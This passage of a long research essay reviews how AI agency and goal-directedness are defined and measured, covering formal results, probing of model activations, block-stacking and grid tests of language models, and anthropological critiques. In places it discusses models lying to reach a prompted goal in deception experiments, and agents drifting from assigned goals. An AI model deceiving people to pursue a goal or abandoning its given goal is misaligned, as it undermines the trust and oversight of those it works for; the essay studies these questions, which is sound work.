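Each of these three programs is only slightly longer than a description of the mouse's policy. Any correct explanation must produce that policy when its planner is applied to its reward, so it cannot be much shorter than the description. The three programs are therefore among the simplest possible explanations, although none of them gives what anyone means by a goal.

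A realistic account of what humans want would probably be much longer, because it would have to include biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay, and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give general arguments that the account would be longer but leave the claim as a conjecture.

They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a mouse that wants cheese and plans well from one that hates cheese and plans terribly. MEG doesn't distinguish them either, because it gives a goal and its opposite the same score.

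These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the right answer in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the goal. All these explanations predict the same behaviour wherever the policy applies, so any of them will do for predicting the mouse, but someone who wants to help it has to know whether to bring cheese or take it away. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that working this out requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want. MEG also makes such an assumption, since it treats an agent with a given goal and skill level as otherwise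 acting as randomly as possible.

### A known goal with unknown beliefs

Knowing a system's goal may still not be enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume, in the observer's favour, that the AI maximises an expected utility the observer can measure and that its beliefs about what each action does in the training environment are correct. They ask which actions the observer can rule out after the environment changes.

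Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives all of them this blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions about the new patients.

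| | Success rate of A | Success rate of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. The training data doesn't show which one it has learned.

The data set some limits on each treatment's success rate. Among patients who received B, 40% had the relevant blood pressure and recovered, so B should work for at least 40% of the new patients and could work for all of them. Among those who received A, 20% had that blood pressure and recovered, and another 20% had it and did not recover, so A's success rate must be between 20% and 80%. The AI could therefore believe that B's advantage over A is anything from 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because this range includes negative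 and positive values, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

If 80% of the training patients had had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would work for at least 80% of the new patients and A for at most 60%. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out an action in this way, for any intervention that sets variables to known values. If the observer and the AI know only which variables the intervention will affect, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the training data show.

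An AI may also have learned a goal of its own that only resembles the one the observer measures. Suppose its idea of recovery covers at least 90% of real recoveries, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest value possible. The observer therefore can't draw certain conclusions about the AI's later choices from good results in training unless they assume some link between the measured goal and the AI's own.

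These are worst-case limits, and knowing more about the causal structure can narrow them. But they apply even to a perfectly rational AI with accurate beliefs about its training environment.

### Extracting a model of the world

An observer can recover what an agent has learned about its environment, given stronger assumptions about the agent's abilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers a policy that takes a goal as one of its inputs. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as collecting a key and then reaching a door, or a choice between two sequences. The paper assumes that the agent can see the whole state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and can get from any state to any other.

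They also assume that the agent is competent. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Their main theorem says that anyone with access to this policy can then estimate the probability P of any transition, meaning that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

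If a transition has a probability of 0.5, an estimate of that probability from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps is off by at most 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error is 0.14. Raising the number of steps to 501 lowers that maximum to about 0.045, so even an unreliable agent must have learned a lot about its environment if it can pursue very long goals.

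The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. The robot can meet its goal either by stepping left and then having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or by stepping right and then having it open more than k times. If the door opens about 70% of the time, a competent robot will step right when k is 30 and left when k is 90, switching near k = 70. The experimenter can therefore estimate how often the door opens by varying k and watching only the robot's first step.

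An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy cannot be used to bound the environment's individual transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly or can't see everything. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents generally can't become competent at every goal in a very large world, so an agent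 need only have learned the transitions that matter for the goals it is good at.

None of this identifies an unknown goal. Richens and colleagues explain that inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and an environment to find a goal, whereas their method uses a policy and a goal to find the environment's rules. The experimenter supplies the goal and assumes that the agent is good at pursuing it. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

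An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue many goals well than to adapt to interventions. If two variables change in the same time step, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which one affects the other. An agent that passes Kenton and colleagues' causal test may need to know this, because an experimenter can change how one variable responds to the other.

### Missing cheese and black holes

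In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard base much of their case against objective measurement of goal-directedness on variations of MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

In one example, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so even random wandering is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition therefore makes any system goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. But MEG gives a system a score of zero for any goal it can't affect. They reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The scores are equal, but because they are all zero, they mean only that this maze provides no evidence of goal-directedness towards the cheese.

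The example exposes a real limitation. A mouse that searches the whole empty maze may want cheese very much, just as people search for keys they left at work, but its score for getting cheese is still zero. An observer could find out whether the mouse wants cheese by putting some in the maze on some days.

They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suspect that the MEG score depends on how one models the mouse's choices, since different moves could lead to different states with the same utility. But the score is zero in that case too, because nothing the mouse does changes the utility. The score can become positive if the observer adds a variable, such as the time until the mouse reaches the hole. If going left leads to the hole sooner and the mouse always goes left, it scores 0.69 for a goal about time.

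Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or relief from hunger. If the maze contains only cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" get the same score. An experimenter can distinguish the two goals by putting cheddar on one side and brie on the other. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar then scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar and zero for wanting cheese in general.

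But there is always a finer description of the goal to test, such as cheddar of a certain age or cheddar that the system can eat today. Experiments can rule out any particular rival description that predicts different behaviour, but no finite number of experiments will leave exactly one goal. This is a good reason not to speak of *the* goal of a system, though an observer can still find that one description predicts much better than another.

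### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard next consider two mice that move at the same time, each observing the other's decision. They draw an arrow from each decision to the other, which creates a loop. The causal graphs that MEG uses can't contain loops, so they conclude that the model breaks down once agents influence each other.

The loop comes from how the example is described. If the mice choose simultaneously, neither can respond to the other's current choice. Each can respond to what it smells and what it has seen before, and both choices then affect who gets the cheese, so the graph has no loop. If the mice keep reacting to each other, the observer can draw a separate pair of decisions for each time step.

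Their policies can still influence each other in a loop, as those of two competing firms do, but game theorists represent this in a separate diagram. To calculate one mouse's MEG, an observer can treat the other mouse as part of the environment. The same method works for the two robots that must choose the same door. If the second robot goes left 80% of the time and the first always goes left, the first has an MEG of 0.69 for the goal of matching the second.

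That score doesn't predict what the first robot will do when its partner changes. If the second robot starts going left only 30% of the time and the first keeps going left, the first robot's score remains 0.69, because MEG scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. To predict whether the first robot will adapt, the observer needs to know what it expects its partner to do. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that these expectations can be very hard to compute, because each agent may be reasoning about the other's reasoning.

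Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score shows only how well a model fits. This is compatible with MacDermott and colleagues' claims and with Dennett's intentional stance. How well a model fits is still a matter of fact, and two observers who agree on the variables and the class of goals should calculate the same score for the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

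### Looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a system's internal states can settle what its goal is when its behaviour doesn't determine it. They imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, although its training and surroundings give an observer reason to say that it seeks cheese. An experimenter could offer it yellow plastic to see which description predicts its behaviour better, but that would be another behavioural test.

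Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, to show that goals are hard to find inside a network. Each task was to separate two clusters of points, whose positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers, called probes, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of probe did better than chance once there were enough networks for a reliable test. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

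The probes could have failed even if the information was there. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. If its task is to multiply by 6, the weights might be 2 and 3, or −2 and −3. If its task is to multiply by −6, they might be 2 and −3, or −2 and 3. Neither weight alone indicates the task, and a linear probe can't separate the two groups of networks. But anyone can identify the task by multiplying the weights, or by giving the network an input of 1 and looking at the output.

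Larger networks have many more equivalent arrangements, since their hidden units can also appear in any order. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to treat these arrangements as equivalent, but 1,000 examples may be far too few. This explanation assumes that the networks had a hidden layer. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe could be responsible, but they think the similar results for linear and non-linear probes suggest a deeper cause.

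The experiment has little bearing on probes that read activations, the values that a network's units take while it processes an input. Such a probe usually studies one trained network on many inputs, so each unit keeps the same place and connections. The weight probes had to compare 1,000 networks whose units had no common arrangement. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, recovered a goal's approximate location from a language model's activations. The weight experiment gives more reason to doubt that a probe trained on some networks will detect goals in others.

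Researchers usually train activation probes on labelled examples, so, as Richens and colleagues point out, it may be unclear whether a probe detected a world model in the network or partly created one. A common check is to alter the activations that seem to represent something and see whether the network acts as if the world had changed. But Richens and colleagues warn that expecting the network to adapt correctly comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model, which the check was supposed to establish.

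Probing may also fail because a system doesn't have a separate internal label for each goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that brain cells in mice that had learned sequences of locations tracked the animal's progress towards a goal. A system organised like this could reach many different goals without such labels. For neural networks, MacDermott and colleagues instead propose calculating MEG for utility functions of the network's own hidden states. This would test whether a goal defined over those states predicts what the network does, so a researcher wouldn't have to find a part of the network that stores the goal.

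## What do tests on language models show?

Researchers can give a language model a goal in its prompt and test how well it pursues that goal, so they don't have to infer the goal from its behaviour. But a model may do badly because it lacks ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal, and argue that earlier measures, including MEG, don't distinguish this from ability.

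### Ability first, then effort

The models in these tests stack blocks in a simulated world that they observe and control through text. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. The simplest task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.

Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when it has nothing else to do. They then simulate the towers that a model with errors of that size would build if it always picked the two blocks it believed to be tallest. The score is

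GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random),

where "actual" is the average height of the model's towers, "achievable" is the average in the simulation, and "random" is the average for two blocks picked at random.

Suppose the blocks are 8, 9 and 10 cm tall. A random pair averages 18 cm and the best pair makes 19 cm. If the model measures each block once, the 9 cm block will look shorter than the 8 cm block about 20% of the time, which falls to about 5% with four measurements of each. A model that could average 18.9 cm but averages 18.6 gains 0.6 cm over a random pair out of a possible 0.9, so it scores 0.67. A less accurate model that averages 18.6 cm scores 1 if that is the best it could do. A model that reliably built the shortest tower would score below zero, whereas MEG would give it a high score.

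In the first of three harder tasks, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. In the third, it also has to measure the heights. For each task, the researchers separately test the skills involved, such as thinking of possible arrangements and building a specified one.

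The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and were run in March and April 2025. Most models did not use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the tasks that involve measuring were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so.

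The scores differ from success rates. No model built the two equal towers perfectly when its actions could go wrong, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high because they built as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect when they only had to build, but no better than the other models in the full task.

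The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether a model rebuilds a collapsed tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the task. But every task involves blocks, and they want to see hundreds of tasks in many domains before treating the measure as established.

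The researchers also checked whether long conversations or a lack of encouragement explained the shortfall. Long conversations can make models less accurate, so the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single conversation. The models usually did better this way than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what it could achieve.

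The score depends on which goal the researchers choose. Companies may train models to keep their answers short, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this could conflict with careful measuring. Suppose the score is the tower's height minus 0.05 cm for each measurement. A model that takes 12 measurements and averages 18.9 cm would then score 18.3. A model that takes 3 and averages 18.6 cm would score 18.45, so it would rank higher even though it looked lazy when only height counted.

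### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on navigating grids. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side, with six wall densities ranging from open floor to a maze. There were ten grids for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and the model tried each grid ten times.

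The model did worse as the grids got harder. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Every move was optimal when there were no walls, but only 66.6% were in mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, swapping its rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model responds to the difficulty of the route rather than to incidental features, such as whether the goal is on the left.

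In some grids, a locked door blocked the route and a key opened it. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal and 75% of the others went towards the key, so detours towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress because of games in its training data. The prompt could also be a cause, since it explains how keys and doors work and states that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that takes this as an instruction might fetch the key even when there is no door. Removing the explanation from the prompt while leaving the key in the grid would test this.

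### What activations reveal

Xu and Rivera made an earlier attempt to detect goal-directedness inside a language model. They trained versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some versions feedback on every token (a word or part of a word) and others feedback on only one or ten random tokens per text. They reasoned that sparse feedback, like the sparse rewards in their definition of goal-directedness, should favour planning ahead. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations which kind of feedback the model had received. The classifier was still over 70% accurate after they trained the models on a different set of problems.

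This shows that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they could not check this independently. They also report a reason for caution from a similar classifier for policies in a simple taxi game. When they altered dozens of a policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, the classifier still rated it about as goal-directed as before.

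In a later study, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11×11 grids, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their real positions but often marked several neighbouring squares.

The activations also changed as the model reasoned in text before each move:

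| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of each square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

A probe could also use the model's activations from before reasoning to predict the next five moves in order 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. It predicted sequences this long better from those activations than from the ones after reasoning. The model seems to go from a rough map and plan to a decision about the next move.

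Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on its own internal map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the grid the probe had recovered. They conclude that many errors come from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. I'm not fully convinced, because the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the recovered one, at about 87% against 82.5%. I would expect the opposite if the recovered grid accurately captured the model's internal map. The researchers attribute this result to reducing an imprecise map to single positions. Replacing activations in one layer with those from a different grid also never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, although replacing them in every layer always did.

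Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, using the same model on a grid with a key and a door. They estimated what the model believed and how much it valued each state, then measured how much value it lost by not taking the best move given those beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though probes recovered the model's location less accurately after reasoning. However, the value estimates are unreliable, since after reasoning they predicted only 45.2% of the model's moves in new states, where guessing would get 25%.

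In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a model acts on something like an internal goal. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write programs with several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its longest words. Before the model began writing a step, they could usually get an English description of it from the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. When they copied these outputs from a run in Python into a run in C++, the model began writing the same step in C++ in roughly nine cases out of ten. The outputs therefore affect what the model does next, and they represent the step itself rather than particular words of code.

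A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't carry an internal state forward over many tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead repeatedly rereads the task in its prompt and compares it with the code so far. When they changed what the attention heads read from the task description partway through a step, the model switched to a different step. If they are right, the prompt is part of the system's memory of its goal, so it is less natural to draw the system's boundary around the weights alone.

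### Telling a frozen model that its actions have changed

A Go program that has stopped learning generally fails the causal test because its only input is the board, so nobody can tell it that its actions now have different effects. A language model can read about such a change even when its weights are frozen.

Suppose a model controls the mouse on the icy floor, and the prompt says that the cheese is probably on the right and that moves succeed 75% of the time. The model should choose right. If the experimenter changes the floor so that moves succeed only 25% of the time, and updates the prompt to say so, the model should choose left. A model that makes this switch adapts within the conversation, although its weights stay the same.

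Whether the model's policy has changed depends on the frame. If the system is the model together with its prompt, its policy is the rule that maps the mouse's situation to a move. That rule has changed, so the system passes. If the system is the weights alone, its policy maps the whole text, including the prompt, to a move. That rule hasn't changed, and the news about the ice is another observation, like the smell that guides a mouse with a fixed reflex. The second frame may be too strict, though, because one could also describe a person as following a single fixed rule that maps everything they have ever heard to everything they do.

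The length of the test also affects the result. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that a frozen model reasoning over a temporary context doesn't persistently update itself. If the experimenter starts a new conversation without mentioning the ice, the model will choose right again, whereas an agent that saves notes between conversations could keep choosing left.

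Some experiments bear on whether models really do adapt:

- Chen et al. (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, let agents explore a website to learn what their actions do before starting a task. On tasks that span several sites, this raised the success rate from 2% to 23%. The websites themselves didn't change, so this isn't quite the causal test, but it shows how easily an experimenter could mistake an agent's ignorance for an inability to adapt.
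- *Code over Words* (2026) addresses "semantic inertia", in which a model falls back on what it learned in training when the current rules contradict it. The proposed remedy is for the model to write the rules as a program, which a conventional planner then uses to choose actions. The model learns to do this from pairs of identical grids with contradictory rules. The model and planner together may therefore pass the causal test where the model alone fails.
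- Arghal and colleagues changed what the key was good for by removing the door, and the model then usually left the key alone. But the missing door is visible in the grid, so a fixed rule for reading grids could produce the same change. A better test would leave the grid alone and change only whether the door needs a key.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a grid game whose dynamics can change during play. The game also has noisy observations, spreading hazards and teleportation, so a low score alone wouldn't show that an agent had failed to adapt to new effects of its actions.

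A model that chooses left on the slippery floor might still only be following a hint in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues' check with a completely slick floor would also help test for this. Once the model has been told that every move is random, it has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves, but a model that has only learned to name the side with the cheese will probably change it anyway.

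Psychologists use a similar method to separate goals from habits. They train an animal or person to earn a reward, then make the reward worthless. Goal-directed behaviour stops, while habitual behaviour continues. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which the experimenter either tells the agent that the reward is now worthless or sets it to zero without saying so. The second option gives the agent no hint, but the agent has to discover the change before it can respond.

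### Whose goal is it?

The main studies of goal-directedness fix different frames:

| Study | System | Goal | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everitt and colleagues | Model, prompt and simulated blocks it can control | Tall or equal towers, set by the prompt | Tower heights, compared with ability at each step |
| Arghal and colleagues | Model, prompt and a full view of the grid | Shortest route, set by the prompt | Moves and activations |
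| Xu and Rivera | Model after extra training | None specified | Activations, labelled by type of training |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Model, list of steps and code so far | Next step on the list | Activations and the code that follows |

A language model's test results can change with the system around it. When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts of the grid that the agent hadn't yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends, even with a record of its past moves. A mapping tool might have helped. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a language model has no agency at all until something connects it to the world, as a sensor and a switch connect a thermostat to a room, which would mean that a test of the weights alone could never find an agent.

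*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) instead requires that the objective belong to the system itself. If a prompt supplies the objective, the prompt can fully explain the behaviour, and the paper reports that no known experiment on deception rules this out. The block and grid tests don't meet this requirement either, because all their goals come from prompts. The causal test doesn't require the objective to be the system's own, since a system can adapt to changed circumstances while pursuing a goal it was given, as an employee can with a target set by a manager.

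*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how five models and people choose their own goals. Most of the models were more likely than people to choose easy goals and to repeat their previous choice, and most favoured whichever goal came first. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but every model drifted to some degree, which a short test could miss.

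There appear to be no published results from the block tests or the full set of grid tests for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of early 2025, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Arghal and colleagues briefly tried GPT-5.1-Thinking on the partly hidden grids, where it too backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. Newer models are much more capable, but they won't necessarily score higher on the block tests, because a more capable model has to achieve more to get the same score.

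## Do the formal results support relational accounts of agency?

The block and grid tests are based on the assumption that researchers can measure goal-directedness in a language model once they have fixed its goal and its surroundings. Timaite and Castelle reject that assumption. They follow the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a measurable quantity and that it is not useful to talk of having more or less of it. They prefer to study when people start to treat something as an agent and hold it accountable. Some languages make this easier to observe. In Samoan, for example, speakers mark the word for "boy" differently when the boy throws a rock than when he falls, which gives an anthropologist clues about whom they regard as an agent.

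Their evidence about AI comes from how its researchers define agents. They check each definition for two groups of features, taken from the work of N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman in linguistic anthropology. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to accomplish something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the behaviour, and that the agent can have a right or a duty to act. All six definitions they tabulate from the mid-1990s include control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any form of accountability, and it is the only one that does not treat agency purely as a property of the individual.

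This is good evidence that AI researchers and anthropologists use the word "agency" differently, but it doesn't show that the AI definitions are wrong. Timaite and Castelle say those definitions are incoherent if accountability is fundamental to agency, but an AI researcher would dispute that accountability is fundamental.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, asks how and on what basis people draw the line between humans and machines. Her work on this began with a Xerox photocopier that customers found too complicated, so her colleagues designed an "intelligent" help system to coach them. But the machine could register only actions that changed its own state, such as opening the lid, and not a user's puzzled look. Moving this boundary between what the machine could and couldn't detect would have required adding a camera or a microphone, whereas Jiang's boundaries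 can move without any physical change.

Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* also draws on Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher. Barad holds that subjects and objects do not exist as separate things before they interact. A material arrangement, such as a laboratory apparatus, makes a "cut" between what observes and what is observed, and a different apparatus makes a different cut. On this view, agency is the continual remaking of such boundaries, not an attribute of anything.

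### Two uses of Bohr

Barad builds on Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics, while Abel and colleagues borrow only his example of a person with a stick. The shared citation is therefore not evidence that physics supports a common conclusion.

According to Bohr, saying that a particle has a definite position makes sense only relative to an experiment that measures position. Such an experiment rules out the one that would give the particle a definite momentum. Barad concludes that the relation between object and apparatus is more basic than either. In *Barad, Bohr, and quantum mechanics*, Faye and Jaksland (2021) argue that Bohr meant something weaker, about what physicists can know and meaningfully describe. They add that other interpretations of quantum mechanics imply a very different picture of reality, and that Barad's theory is at best consistent with the physics. The theory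 has to be judged by its usefulness as social theory.

Reference frames for agency also lack the mutual exclusivity that makes Bohr's case strange. Position and momentum need experiments that can't be performed together, but an observer can apply two frames to the same system without conflict. The delivery program with an actor and a critic counts as two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarse model, and both models accurately describe the same trips.

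Barad would also reject the word "arbitrary", which Abel and colleagues use for the commitments in a frame. In a passage that Suchman quotes, Barad writes that we are responsible for the world because it results from practices we help shape, not because it is "an arbitrary construction of our choosing". Rewiring a machine changes what it can do, not just how its boundary is described.

Relational accounts combine several claims, and the formal results don't support them equally:

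- Whether something gets called an agent depends on who describes it.
- Agency consists in a relation between a system and its surroundings.
- Agency is spread over people, tools and institutions, so no part has it alone.

### The describer

Frame-dependence fits well with the claim that agency is relative to a describer, at least if that claim is about how agency is measured. Two observers who choose different variables can disagree about whether the same thermometer or mouse is an agent without either being mistaken.

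But the two accounts involve different kinds of describers. Abel and colleagues compare frames to the levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr explained vision, which are the hardware, the algorithm, and the problem the algorithm solves. Two scientists who work at different levels needn't disagree about anything, and two who adopt the same frame should get the same answer. The people Timaite and Castelle have in mind can share a language and a culture, talk to the same chatbot, and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

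The accounts also differ over whether someone who describes a system as an agent can be wrong. Timaite and Castelle discuss experiments on deception in which the prompt tells a language model what it wants to achieve. They argue that such a prompt already treats the model as an agent that is obliged to follow instructions and able to anticipate others. By their standard, language models really are agents, but only for the researchers who ascribe these qualities to them.

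Under the causal test, those researchers can be wrong. Suppose a model lies in 40% of runs when a lie would help it reach the goal in its prompt. If the experimenter tells it that lying no longer helps, and it still lies in 40% of runs, the researchers have no evidence that it lies to reach the goal. If the rate falls to 5%, they have some evidence, even if nobody had thought of the model as an agent before. The prompt supplied the goal in both cases, so Timaite and Castelle are right that the experiment cannot show where the goal came from, but it can show whether the behaviour depends on its consequences.

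### The surroundings

The causal definition makes agency relational in a straightforward sense because it concerns how a system's actions affect the world. Kenton and colleagues note that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

Someone who thinks agency belongs to individuals can accept all of this. Salt needs water to dissolve, but it is still soluble in a dry jar. Similarly, the mouse may still be an agent when the maze has no cheese. Defining agency by reference to the surroundings doesn't by itself make it a relation rather than a disposition.

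The identical rocks that fit their pipes are a harder case for the individual view, because the causal test distinguishes them only by their history. But a defender of that view can still say that the plumber, not the rock, is the agent.

Accountability can also affect whether the test finds an agent. Suppose a software contractor can review code before delivering it. The review takes time worth 100 and cuts the chance of a serious bug from 30% to 10%. If the client charges the contractor 1,000 for each bug, the review saves 200 on average, so the contractor does it. If the code then becomes so tangled that a review only cuts the chance to 25%, the average saving falls to 50 and the contractor stops reviewing. Because the contractor's policy responds to how reviews affect bugs, the test finds an agent in a model whose only variables are the review and the bug. The review is the agent's decision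 and the bug is its utility.

If the client drops the charge, the contractor skips the review in both cases. The policy no longer responds to anything in the model, so the test finds no agent. The contractor has the same skills as before, and only the client's treatment of the contractor has changed.

This comes closer to what Timaite and Castelle want than frame-dependence does, because here the verdict depends on whether people hold someone to account. But accountability in this example is a cause of behaviour, not a status that others confer. A client who calls the contractor responsible but never charges for a bug gets no reviews. The result also depends on using a narrow set of variables. If the model includes the contractor's free time, the contractor counts as an agent with or without the charge.

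### The parts and the whole

Suchman uses Dawn Goodwin's study of anaesthesia to illustrate how a capacity to act can be spread out. During an operation, the work of keeping the patient alive passes from the patient's body to an arrangement of practitioners, machines and routines, and then back. Suchman also describes Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon sees inside the body through a camera and monitors. The nurses who set up the equipment become more important to the operation, although they stand at the edge of the picture.

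One could formally test whether a capacity is spread across a system's parts by freezing each part and checking whether the rest still adapts. The delivery program passes this test because the van's route responds to roadworks only if neither the actor nor the critic is frozen. Kenton and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that goal-directed intelligence can emerge from a system whose components are not agents.

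This supports only part of the claim, because the actor and the critic each count as an agent with its own goal, though neither can pursue tips alone. And in the coarse model, the pair becomes one larger individual with the same labels as a single driver.

The same thing would happen with a ventilator whose settings an anaesthetist adjusts after reading a monitor. If the experimenter changes how the settings affect the patient's oxygen level, the settings will adapt only if both the monitor and the anaesthetist are in place. The algorithm would label the settings a decision, the oxygen level a utility and the monitor's reading a chance variable, but it has no label for a part that contributes some of the agency.

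On the other hand, these labels apply to variables rather than bodies, so the graph doesn't require one person to choose the settings. An anaesthetist, a nurse and a hospital protocol could determine them jointly, and the graph would look the same. The formalism therefore depends less on individual agents than its critics might expect, but this is because it doesn't represent who chooses the settings.

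### What an experiment can find

Defenders of formal definitions can accept that any judgment about agency depends on a frame, but reply that once the frame is fixed, whether something is an agent is a matter of fact. Two people who disagree about whether a program is an agent can agree on the variables, change how its actions affect the world, and see whether its policy changes, and the result won't depend on how they feel about the program.

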